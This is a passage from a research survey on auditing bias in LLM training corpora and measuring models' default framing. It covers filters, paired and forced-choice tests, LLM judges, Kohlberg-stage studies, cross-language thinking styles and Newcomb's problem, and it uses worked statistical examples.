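The audit so far would miss a sentence such as "Researchers have shown that analysis prevents errors, while defenders of intuition claim that experts can trust their instincts." It introduces one side's view with "shown" and the other's with "claim", without ranking the two. The word lists that Patel and Pavlick used contain other cues of this kind. "Argues" suggests that a point still needs defending. "Dismissed as" conveys a low opinion, while "called" is neutral. Some verbs also indicate how something happened. "Coerced into accepting", unlike "accepted", means that the person accepted unwillingly.

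A researcher can count such words separately for each side. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a sample contains 200 sentences reporting the views of people who defend intuition and 200 reporting those of people who defend analysis. "Claim" introduces the view in 40 sentences of the first group and 16 of the second, or 20% and 8%. The difference is 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 19. This doesn't establish slant, since "claim" may be fair if the evidence for the first group's views is weaker. The researcher should therefore compare statements with similar support.

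Word lists also miss some slant. Reporting verbs, for example, occur in only 29% of Patel and Pavlick's sentence pairs. Researchers can use a language model to look for subtler cues in context, including "as good as" comparisons, but then they need to check for the model's errors too. For text that spreads by copying, such as state media articles, they can search for matching phrases.

### Mentions and copies

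A passage can mention a ranking without endorsing it. For example, a search for "more advanced" would find the sentence "There is little support for the idea that analysis is more advanced," which rejects the ranking. Researchers should put rejected and quoted rankings in their own categories rather than delete them, because the model trains on those words too.

Surface features can mislead classifiers as well. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to look for African American Language, a variety of English, in open corpora. Native speakers checked some of the results from C4, a large collection of web text, and found identifiable features of the variety in only 23% of the checked texts to which the classifier had given a probability of 90% or more. Many of the false hits contained search terms or the names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

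The ratio also depends on how duplicated pages are counted. Suppose that 100 of the 700 passages favouring analysis are copies of one article. Counting that article once changes the ratio from 700/300 = 2.3 to 601/300 = 2.0. If the model trained on every copy, 2.3 better describes its training text, since each copy contributes to the loss, but 2.0 is a better measure of how widely writers hold the view. Some developers remove duplicates before training, as *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) describes for DCLM-Baseline, so the audit should use the version of the dataset that the model trained on.

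Copies also make the interval too narrow, because 100 copies are not 100 independent observations. Different articles from one website cause the same problem, though less severely. Ceron and colleagues avoided this in their check on news outlets by resampling whole websites instead of single documents.

### How filters change what remains

Most web text never reaches a model. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports that 13% of its data survived an attempt to reproduce RefinedWeb's filters. Many developers also use a small classifier to score each page for quality, and discard pages below a threshold. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes two of these quality filters. The FineWeb-Edu filter was trained on a language model's ratings of how educational pages were. The DCLM filter was trained on examples of instructions with answers and on popular posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for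 simple explanations. FineWeb-Edu favours educational material, while DCLM has more conversational text.

Such a preference could change the balance of opinion in the training text without altering any individual sentence. Suppose a filter keeps 30% of the textbook passages and 10% of the essay passages in the earlier invented mixture. Textbooks then make up 82% of what remains, up from 60%, and the share favouring analysis rises from 70% to 81%.

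Real filters respond to style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale from 0 to 5, and two other filters showed larger increases. Depending on the filter, 5% to 7% of the pages went from a score of 2 or less to passing the usual threshold of 3. The rewriting may have introduced some errors, so these figures are approximate.

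Filters also affect whose writing stays in the training text. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with White Americans. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that filters trained on Wikipedia and similar sources favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

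Crude word lists can remove a subject along with the abuse they target. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) studied sentences flagged by at least one of four filters. A list of sexual terms flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Human annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they saw, although there were only two annotators and their sample was chosen to include many cases on which automated systems disagreed.

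There is less evidence that filters reverse the balance of opinion. In the audit by Ceron and colleagues, all the training sets leaned the same way on each of the eight policy issues, despite differences in filtering. The less curated Pile and RefinedWeb differed from the two OLMo 3 sets mainly in how strong some stances were, especially on foreign and economic policy. But these were different collections of text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a filter. That would require coding the same pages before and after filtering, which none of these studies did for rankings of ways of reasoning.

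Some text is missing before any filter runs because website owners can ask AI companies not to collect their pages. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 58% of politically neutral news outlets blocked OpenAI's crawler, the program that collects web pages, compared with 20% of left-leaning and 4% of right-leaning outlets. Between 2020 and 2025, strongly partisan websites' share of FineWeb, a large web dataset, rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. The paper doesn't claim that blocking caused the increase.

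### Models with closed corpora

None of these methods works directly on a commercial model whose developer keeps the corpus secret. Researchers can use an open corpus as a stand-in, as Xu and colleagues did with RedPajama for Llama 3. Open corpora are similar to one another, which gives some reason to expect a similar lean in a closed one, but a closed corpus may contain text that open ones lack. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde, among others, allowed OpenAI's crawlers while blocking other companies', a difference they attribute to licensing agreements. An audit of public web text can't determine how much such sources contribute to a closed corpus, or whether their articles present analysis or intuition more favorably.

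## Measuring a model's default framing

A researcher who has measured the slant in a corpus needs a comparable figure for the model's answers, and that figure depends heavily on how the researcher questions the model.

### Free writing and forced choice

The most realistic method is to let the model write about the subject, as it would for a user, and then classify the result. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) did this for 212 political issues in *IssueBench*. They collected 3,916 templates from real requests for writing help, such as "write a blog about", and removed any words that suggested an opinion. They combined 1,000 of these templates with each issue and took five responses per prompt from each of eight models. A language model then rated every response from 1 (only positive about the issue) to 5 (only negative). If at least half of a model's responses on an issue had the same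 rating, the researchers counted that rating as the model's default stance.

Every model had a default stance on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 issues, neutral on 69 of them and positive or negative on the other 111. It wrote positively about some contested subjects, such as gender-inclusive language, almost regardless of the template. Stronger defaults were harder to override. The more often the model wrote only positively about an issue when given no direction, the less often it wrote only negatively when told to (a correlation of −0.65).

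A similar test could have the model write blog posts, speeches and lesson plans about intuition and analysis. It would capture what users read, including neutral answers. But many of the texts might never compare the two, and a five-point rating would miss subtler cues such as "just as good as". Someone also has to rate the texts. *POW* (2025) describes a more focused version, where the model writes a short essay on each statement in a questionnaire and an assessor rates it. Models refuse this task less often than they refuse to give their opinion directly.

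Forced choice avoids the rating problem by giving the model a list of answers to choose from. Many researchers use the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements and four possible answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends this format on the grounds that it is consistent and that free writing would take too much computation in a study with millions of responses.

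Forcing a model to choose an answer can create an opinion. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave the test to ten models without telling them that they had to pick an answer. Even the model that answered most often gave no answer for about a quarter of the statements, and four models never picked one. The researchers then compared forced answers with free writing for GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free writing, and Mistral did the same on 23. The writing prompts also demanded a clear stance, so the freedom to stay neutral can't explain the difference. No statement shifted from disagreement to agreement, so at least one of the formats seems to favour agreeing or disagreeing regardless of the statement.

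The problem is milder in newer models. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats in seven open-weight models. The scores correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the political scale in 70.6% of cases.

### Paired comparisons and matched prompts

In a paired comparison, the model chooses between two options, such as an analytic and an intuitive job applicant. This is the most direct way to test how a model ranks the options, but its choice may depend on something other than their content. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) gave six models 300 comparisons with a known numerical answer. The models tended to repeat whichever comparative word the prompt contained. They rarely answered "equal" by mistake when the wording was neutral, but when the prompt included "equal", the error rate reached 94% in the worst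 case.

A model asked "Is analysis more reliable than intuition?" could answer "more" simply because it favors that word. Asking again with the terms swapped lets this bias help each side once. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) uses a related safeguard for factual questions. It asks both "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?", so a model that simply agrees gets one of them wrong. Paired comparisons also force the model to rank the two terms, and swapping doesn't fix that.

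Researchers can compare a model's responses to matched prompts, which differ in a single element. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses pairs of requests from opposing political sides. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), Anthropic's score covers how well a model engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses. To test how a model frames different ways of reasoning, a researcher could request one essay urging people to trust their intuition and another urging them to trust analysis. If the first came back shorter and full of warnings, that would reveal a lean that might not appear in the model's answers to direct questions about it.

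Macmillan-Scott and colleagues instead paired prompts that asked the same policy question in different terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Across their topics, changing the term reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for three closed models. These reversals show how a prompt's framing affects the model's answer, so they don't reveal its default framing. The terms may also carry different assumptions, so some reversals could be reasonable responses to what the question implies.

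### A paired test in numbers

Suppose a researcher writes 200 descriptions, each of two colleagues with equal track records, one analytic and one intuitive. The model chooses which one should lead a project. It gets each description twice, with the order of the colleagues swapped the second time. The researcher assigns the names at random so that a preference for "Anna" over "Ben" doesn't favour either style.

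| Model's choice in the two versions | Pairs | Score for analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic colleague both times | 110 | 1 |
| Intuitive colleague both times | 30 | 0 |
| Whoever came first | 50 | 0.5 |
| Whoever came second | 10 | 0.5 |

When the analytic colleague came first, the model chose that colleague in 110 + 50 = 160 of 200 cases, or 80%. When the analytic colleague came second, it did so in 110 + 10 = 120 cases, or 60%. The preference rate is the average, 70%. Testing only the first order would have overstated the rate by 10 points.

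For the confidence interval, the unit is the pair, since two answers about the same colleagues are not independent. The variance of the pair scores is

(110 × 1² + 60 × 0.5²) / 200 − 0.7² = 0.135

The standard error is √(0.135 / 200) = 0.026, so the 95% interval is 70% plus or minus 5.1 percentage points, or about 65% to 75%. Treating the 400 answers as independent would give plus or minus 4.5 points, which is too narrow.

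A model that always chose whoever came first would score exactly 50%, which looks perfectly neutral. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. They gave the Political Compass Test to eight models under 300 combinations of language, wording and answer format, and averaged over reversed orders of the options. The smallest model, with a billion parameters, landed near the centre of the compass, but it gave a "strongly" answer to nearly 80% of the statements. Its answers pointed in each political direction about half the time, as chance would predict. It landed near the centre because its answers didn't depend on the content of the statements, not because they were moderate. The researcher should therefore report the number of order-driven pairs, here 60 of 200, next to the preference rate.

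### Benevolence bias, measured against people

The paired test compares the model with an even split. In *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead compare the model with people. They define benevolence bias as a tendency to give kinder, safer and more socially approved answers than people do. Their human baseline comes from the World Values Survey, two long-running American surveys and an international study of decisions under risk. They selected 406 questions in six categories, including harm aversion and social desirability (presenting oneself in an approved light). They gave the model a real respondent's demographic profile and had it answer as that person. They repeated this for many respondents to get a distribution of answers to compare with the human one.

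The main measure, Benevolence Tendency Bias, ranks a question's N options from least to most benevolent and gives option i the weight i/N:

BTB = Σ (i/N) × Fᵢ − Σ (i/N) × Gᵢ

Fᵢ is the share of the model's answers on option i, and Gᵢ is the share of people's answers. If people split 10%, 30%, 40% and 20% across four options and the model splits 5%, 20%, 45% and 30%, the weighted sums are 0.75 for the model and 0.675 for people, so the bias is 0.075. A second measure, the win rate, is the share of cases in which the model's answer is more benevolent than the person's, with ties counting as half.

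Across 18 models (the paper's main table lists 23), the average bias was 0.027. On a four-option question, that equals about 11% of respondents moving up one option. Harm aversion had the largest bias, at 0.066, followed by social desirability at 0.059, while emotional softening had almost none. The average win rate was 52.7%, with 50% meaning parity.

When Li and colleagues translated the prompts into Chinese, the size of the bias changed in some categories for the three models tested, but its direction never did. The framing of the task had a more consistent effect. The bias was positive in all three framings, but it was largest when the models answered as themselves, smaller when they played a respondent, and smallest when they predicted what the respondent would choose. In the Qwen3 family, the bias grew from almost nothing at 0.6 billion parameters to a clear lean at 32 billion.

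To find out where the bias came from, the researchers compared Qwen2.5 base models with their post-trained, instruction-tuned versions. The tuned version was more benevolent at four of five model sizes. They conclude that the bias enters mainly in post-training, but this conclusion rests on one family of models and on survey questions that base models may not answer reliably. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites research in which base models' answers varied so much with phrasing that surveys couldn't measure their political bias. If a small or base model answers partly at random, a larger measured bias after tuning or scaling could reflect a better grasp of the questions as well as a new preference.

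*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) describes a fairer way to make the comparison. The researchers showed each model a real person's answers to other questions before asking the target question, and repeated this with many respondents' answers. With this method, instruction tuning had a relatively small effect on political bias in most cases, although it sometimes reversed the lean.

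Li and colleagues also tried to correct the bias without retraining. Asking the models to reconsider their answers helped only partly. A calculation on the answer probabilities did better:

P*(a) ∝ P(a | persona, question) / P(a | neutral, question)^α

Here, a is an answer, and the neutral prompt describes no particular person. Dividing by the neutral prompt's probabilities removes some of the preference the model has without a persona, and α sets how much. If the model gives the kinder of two answers 80% with the persona and 70% with the neutral prompt, the corrected share is 72% at α = 0.5 and 63% at α = 1. For Qwen3-32B, all six categories came close to the human baseline at an α of about 0.5, and several overshot it at 1. The researchers could recognise the right setting because they had human answers to compare with. The method adjusts only multiple-choice probabilities, so it wouldn't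 correct an essay.

A human baseline can hide a model's preference for one thing over another if people share that preference. De Neys and Raoelison found that people prefer deliberation to intuition, so a model that matched people perfectly would show no bias by this measure but would still rank deliberation higher.

### How a single wording misleads

A researcher can get every other detail right and still reach the wrong conclusion by asking in only one way. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, compare wordings such as "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men". They define framing disparity as the difference between a model's bias under positive and negative wording:

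FD = Bias(P⁺) − Bias(P⁻)

P⁺ is the set of prompts with favourable wording, P⁻ is the set with unfavourable wording, and Bias is whatever score the benchmark normally uses. One of their benchmarks, BBQ, describes a situation involving two people and asks a question that the description doesn't settle, so the right answer is "unknown". A positive bias score means that the model's guesses follow stereotypes, and a negative score means that they go against them. These are three models' scores for questions about disability:

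| Model | Positive wording | Negative wording | Framing disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −13.3 | 28.1 | −41.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.1 | 43.7 | −26.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.6 | 4.9 | −4.3 |

The Llama model appears to lean against stereotypes about disabled people when asked only positively worded questions, but appears strongly prejudiced when asked only negatively worded ones. Across the benchmark, bias was about twice as large under negative wording, but neither wording is always the stricter test. On a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful statements, the Llama model gave harmful responses to 8.8% of the positively worded prompts and 3.5% of the negatively worded ones.

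Averaging scores across positive and negative wordings can also hide discrimination. In a test of yes-or-no decisions about people, Gemma 3 12B favoured non-binary people over men under positive wording (0.215) and men over non-binary people under negative wording (−0.247). The average is close to zero, although the model discriminated in both conditions. Some of the difference between the two wordings may reflect a difference in meaning, since being less emotional isn't quite the same as being more rational.

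In Lim and colleagues' remedy, the model answers a question, rewrites the question with the opposite wording, draws up a guideline for a fair answer and then revises its first answer. On BBQ, this reduced the average bias by 93% and the framing disparity by 92% across eight models, but it requires four model calls per question. A researcher measuring a model's default framing shouldn't use it, because ordinary users see the first answer.

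### People and language models as judges

Researchers normally check an LLM judge against human labels on a small sample. For IssueBench, two of its authors labelled 500 responses and disagreed on only 14. The best LLM judge scored 0.77 against their labels on macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each category equal weight, where 1 is perfect. Its score rose to 0.88 when "only positive" and "mostly positive" were merged into one category, and the two matching negative categories into another. The judge almost never labelled a positive text as negative, so it was better at detecting which way a text leaned than how strongly.

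Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used three LLM judges and took the median score. Any two judges put a response in the same category (for, against or neutral) 70% to 78% of the time for the open-weight models, but 40% to 58% of the time for the closed models. The median scores had a correlation of 0.85 with human ratings on a sample of 200 responses, but all of those responses came from the open-weight models.

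Disagreement between judges affects some statistics more than others. Using any one of the three judges instead of all three changed the estimated framing effects by an average of only 0.09 points on a five-point scale. But the share of free-text pairs in which new terminology reversed the model's position ranged from 7.8% to 20.5%, depending on the judge. Small differences between judges may barely change an average, but they can move a response across the midpoint and so change whether a pair counts as a reversal. Counts of how often a model "favours analysis" are sensitive to the choice of judge for the same reason.

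Judges can also apply different standards. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which OpenAI's GPT-5 regraded 250 prompts that Claude had graded. Their grades differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

Agreement among judges doesn't rule out a slant that they all share. Using models from different companies as judges doesn't guarantee that their slants will differ. In IssueBench, the models' stances were nearly identical, with an average divergence of at most 0.02 between any two models on a scale from 0 to 1. Human judges may also share a lean towards analysis, as De Neys and Raoelison's participants did.

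One way to test a judge is to swap the two terms in a passage. Suppose a judge scores passages from −2 (strongly favours intuition) to +2 (strongly favours analysis). It gives +2 to a passage praising analysis and −1 to the same passage with "analysis" and "intuition" swapped. An even-handed judge would give +2 and −2. Half the sum of the two scores, +0.5, estimates the judge's own lean, and an average over many passages would be more reliable. The passages should contain praise rather than facts, because swapping the terms in "analysis needs working memory" produces a false statement that a judge could reasonably treat differently. It also helps to give the judge detailed instructions, such as to mark every use of "mature" or "advanced" instead of giving an overall impression.

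### Checks before calling a result a default

A model's measured lean should stay the same when the question is reworded. In their 2024 experiments, Röttger and colleagues asked models for opinions in ten nearly identical ways, such as "your view" and "your thoughts". GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 14. Both models still stayed in the same left-libertarian quarter of the political compass, so their overall lean was much more stable than their individual answers.

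For a default framing, it makes more sense to require the same direction in nearly all paraphrases and to report the range. Requiring the same answer to every paraphrase would be too strict. Kim and colleagues count a case as correct only if the model answers every version of the question correctly, and they found that a model can have good average accuracy and still score near zero. But most of their cases have more than 50 yes-or-no versions, so a model that got each version right 90% of the time, independently, would almost never get them all right.

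The model should also favour the same option in both orders, as it does in the invented test, where it favoured analysis 80% of the time in one order and 60% in the other. For questionnaires, testing both orders means reversing the list of answers. Debevc and colleagues calculated that a model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 4.36 towards authoritarianism on a scale that ends at 10.

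Repeated runs show whether an answer is typical. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked each question five times. Most models seldom contradicted themselves in multiple choice, but Qwen 3.6 27B contradicted itself in 17% of cases when the question contained a politically loaded premise. Greedy decoding hides such variation. If two answers have probabilities of 51% and 49%, the model will give the first one every time until a small change of wording makes the second more likely. Debevc and colleagues found that at low temperatures, answers were less random but more sensitive to the prompt.

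Testing in other languages is the most demanding check, because translation can change the question. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* warns that machine translation sometimes alters the stance of a survey item, so a speaker of each language should review the prompts. Across the 14 languages that Debevc and colleagues tested, the choice of language often moved a model's score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to 10, usually without changing the broad pattern. If a lean towards analysis appears in English but not in Slovenian, the researcher can still call it a default in English. Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims to the setting tested. The evidence could support the claim "this model ranks analysis above intuition in English blog posts", but not "this model believes that analysis is superior".

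## Do models rank some ways of reasoning above others?

De Neys and Raoelison tested for a ranking directly and found that ChatGPT rated deliberation above intuition. Most other research records less direct evidence, such as which kind of argument a model uses or which thinkers it leaves out. A model can use one style of reasoning without ranking it above others, just as a person can argue from moral principle without looking down on people who argue from the law.

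No published experiment appears to have varied how a training corpus ranks styles of reasoning and then measured the effect on a model. The studies below therefore can't show whether a model's default preference for one style came from its training text. One experiment did change a model's view of how to reason, but it used rewards instead of text.

### Moral reasoning

In 1969 the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg proposed that moral reasoning develops through six stages. Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, describe them roughly as follows:

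| Stage | Level | What the person appeals to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pre-conventional | Avoiding punishment |
| 2 | Pre-conventional | Self-interest and the exchange of favours |
| 3 | Conventional | Other people's approval and social norms |
| 4 | Conventional | Law, authority and social order |
| 5 | Post-conventional | Fairness and individual rights, even against the law |
| 6 | Post-conventional | Universal ethical principles |

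In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug to save his dying wife. Kohlberg assigned each answer a stage of moral reasoning based on the reason given, not the decision. "No, because society depends on people obeying the law" is a Stage 4 answer, and "yes, because her right to live outweighs the owner's right to property" is a Stage 5 answer.

The theory itself ranks later stages of reasoning as more sophisticated. Critics object that it favours individualistic cultures, has a gender bias and neglects intuition and emotion. A model trained on textbooks that explain the theory could learn its ranking, perhaps without the objections.

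Tanmay and colleagues gave seven models the Defining Issues Test. After each dilemma, the model reads 12 considerations and ranks the four most important. A Stage 5 or 6 consideration earns four points if ranked first, three if second, two if third and one if fourth. The total is multiplied by 10, so a model whose first and third choices belong to those stages scores 10 × (4 + 2) = 60. In 2023 GPT-4 scored about as high as typical graduate students, while GPT-3 did no better than chance. On two of the nine dilemmas, no model did better than chance.

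Newer models seem to favour the later stages more uniformly. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six dilemmas, including Heinz's. They used three types of prompt: a plain question, a request to reason step by step and a request to answer as a moral philosopher. LLM judges assigned a stage to each of more than 600 responses.

| Stage | Models | People (approximate) |
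|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

Kohlberg's stages 5 and 6 account for 86% of the models' responses, compared with about 20% for people. The average stage was 5.20 for the plain question and 5.61 for the philosopher prompt, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The human figures are less reliable than they look because the paper attributes them partly to the Moral Machine study, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare and didn't sort them into these stages.

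### How far the models are from people

Kasat and colleagues measure the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

JSD = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

P is the models' distribution, Q is people's, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The pooled figures in the table give ½ × 0.371 + ½ × 0.340, or about 0.36. The paper reports a mean of 0.71 across models.

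The mean of the models' separate divergences can be higher than the divergence of their pooled answers, because pooling averages out the differences between models. Suppose one model always answers at Stage 5 and another always at Stage 6. Measured against the same human figures, their divergences are 0.68 and 0.85, with a mean of 0.77. Their pooled answers have a divergence of 0.63.

Pooling may not explain the whole difference, because the paper's figures also conflict. The paper gives the range across models as about 0.20 to 0.76 in one place, but puts every model above 0.60 in another. The pooled table has 10% of responses at Stage 4. In a breakdown by model, only two models have Stage 4 responses, at about 11% each, which would be less than 2% overall. In all the figures, the models are at later stages than people, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

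### Whether post-training explains the moral default

Kasat and colleagues suggest that alignment training, their term for this kind of post-training, taught the models to sound morally mature without the reasoning to match. They call this "moral ventriloquism" and acknowledge that they haven't proved that the training is the cause.

Their own comparisons give the idea limited support. The type of training had no significant main effect on the stage (p = 0.065). The 13 models also appear to include no base model, so the study can't show what the models would have written before post-training. As a partial substitute, the authors cite Qwen3-30B Coder, a coding model that they say received less moral training and scored lower. But its average stage was 5.33, higher than the 5.00 of the general-purpose Qwen3-32B.

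The authors also concede that the argument may be circular. Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what models are rewarded for in post-training, such as appeals to rights and dignity, so a high score might reflect only shared vocabulary. The LLM judges had similar training and may respond to the same vocabulary.

Another part of the argument is that the models barely adapt their reasoning to the problem. Their average stage varied only from 5.28 to 5.61 across the six dilemmas, but their decisions varied much more. They nearly always broke the rule in the trolley problem and nearly always followed it in a dilemma about whether a doctor should tell the truth. They seem to have responded to the details of each case while justifying their choices in similar terms.

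There is better evidence that post-training can move models towards answers people approve of. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predicted human decisions. In bargaining and other games with several rounds, where people retaliate and return favours, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In games with a single round, the post-trained versions predicted better about four times as often as the base models, and their predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, a standard solution in game theory in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts models from what people do towards what they should do according to theory. The games didn't test moral stages, so the finding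 makes Kasat and colleagues' explanation more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

A preference for Stages 5 and 6 could be justified. Half of adults reason from law and order, but how common a way of reasoning is doesn't show whether it is right. The human figures would be the right baseline for a model meant to imitate people. To find out whether the model matches its training text, a researcher would compare it with the mix of stages in written discussions of moral dilemmas, which may contain more philosophy than everyday conversation does. Testing whether the preference is justified requires a standard that doesn't come from Kohlberg. For example, people who have faced a similar dilemma could judge the model's advice after someone has rewritten it without the moral vocabulary.

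### Analytic and holistic thinking

Cultural psychologists distinguish an analytic style of reasoning, which focuses on individual objects and formal logic, from a holistic style, which gives more weight to context and relationships. They have found the analytic style more common among North Americans and the holistic style more common among East Asians. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, tested whether a model's style changes with the language of the prompt. They gave GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, the same tasks 100 times each in English and Chinese, according to Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*.

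One task used the argument that everything made of plants is healthy, cigarettes are made of plants, and so cigarettes are healthy. The conclusion is false but follows from the premises. The models were more likely to accept the logic in English than in Chinese. In Chinese they also attributed people's behaviour more to circumstances and less to personality. The language affected practical advice too. Given two insurance slogans, GPT leaned towards "your future" in English and "your family's future" in Chinese, according to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*.

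Lu and colleagues found that when an English prompt told the model it was an average person born and living in China, its answers became closer in style to those it gave in Chinese. They think the differences between the English and Chinese answers probably come from cultural patterns in the training text, but they didn't compare the models with any corpus.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, object that each task had only 4 to 12 items. A hundred runs show how reliably a model answers those items, but not how it would answer others. Sun and Wang wrote 30 to 60 new items for each of their four main experiments and tested eight newer models. The language of the prompt had no overall effect, although it influenced a few models on some tasks.

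Their study has problems too. They couldn't repeat the original tasks exactly because Lu and colleagues hadn't released the items, and they required the models to justify every answer, which may have changed the answers. In their experiment on the causes of behaviour, they told the models to respond as an average Chinese person in both languages. In the earlier study, a similar instruction had brought the English answers closer to the Chinese ones, so this one could have removed the difference they were looking for.

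*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results from tests of GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 in both languages, with 100 runs for each combination. Chinese prompts shifted the models' answers about the causes of behaviour in the same direction as in people, but only slightly. On a seven-point scale, ratings of individual causes fell from 4.74 to 4.68, and ratings of collective causes rose from 2.93 to 3.05.

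In another task, the models chose which two of three things belong together, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog. Pairing the seagull with the sky is relational, the choice more typical of East Asians, while pairing it with the dog is categorical. The average relational score was nearly the same in both languages. But the paper's separate averages for each model and for ERNIE in each language imply that the two models changed in opposite directions:

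| Model | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.30 | 8.90 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 6.78 | 5.30 |
| Average | 7.04 | 7.10 |

In this task, the American model became more relational in Chinese, as the research on people would predict, but the Chinese model became less relational. The American model was also more relational overall, so the developer's country was a poor predictor of a model's style. Hu and colleagues suggest that overlapping web data and post-training may have blended or hidden the cultural patterns in the training text, but their experiment didn't test this.

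None of these tasks required models to say which style is better. A model could pair the seagull with the sky and still describe analysis as more mature when someone asks about thinking styles. What counts as a justified answer also differs between tasks. Logic determines whether the conclusion about cigarettes follows from the premises, so that answer should be the same in any language, but a model could reasonably reject the argument when asked whether it is convincing. For the causes of behaviour, researchers could use cases in which they know the real cause. The seagull has no correct partner, so the best available comparison is with people who speak each language.

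### Newcomb's problem and decision theory

Decision theory offers a clearer test because its main theories recommend different actions. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes. A player sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A highly accurate predictor has already forecast the choice. The opaque box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

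Causal decision theory judges an action by what it brings about. The money is already in place, so taking both boxes gives the player $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what it indicates, and taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that the box is full. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected winnings are

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

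Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

A newer approach, functional decision theory, treats a decision as the output of a procedure that the predictor can also work through. It, too, recommends taking only one box.

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with better scores on decision theory and on general benchmarks were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Those models are now old, but the question set, DTBench, is still in use. DTBench has 407 capability questions with objectively correct answers and 130 attitude questions without them, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives examples of both, including an attitude question about what exact copies should do when they play a game against each other and a capability question about whether someone about to face Newcomb's problem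 with two transparent boxes should wear a sleep mask.

The correlation could arise because choosing one box is right and better reasoners work that out. It could also arise because the stronger models trained on more text that favours one box, or because post-training rewarded that answer. The capability questions can rule out another explanation, that a model chooses one box because it misunderstands the problem.

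In an informal test in early 2026, seven leading models gave their "personal" answer to Newcomb's problem, and all seven took one box. Philosophers are much more divided, and in a 2020 survey the largest group, about 39%, preferred both boxes. The test's author suggests five explanations for the agreement among models. The training text may favour taking one box, or the argument for it may be easier to put into words. Human raters may have rewarded that choice because it sounds thoughtful or cooperative. The choice may be tied to other traits that make a model more accurate, or it may be correct.

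A follow-up question replaced the $1 million with $1,001 to test how much the models relied on the usual argument. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one box is now worth about $991 on average and both boxes about $1,010, so evidential decision theory recommends taking both. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to both boxes. Grok did much the same calculation as DeepSeek but still took one box, which suggests that expected winnings didn't decide its answer. This is only weak evidence, since the test involved a single conversation with each model.

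### How rewards changed Kimi's view

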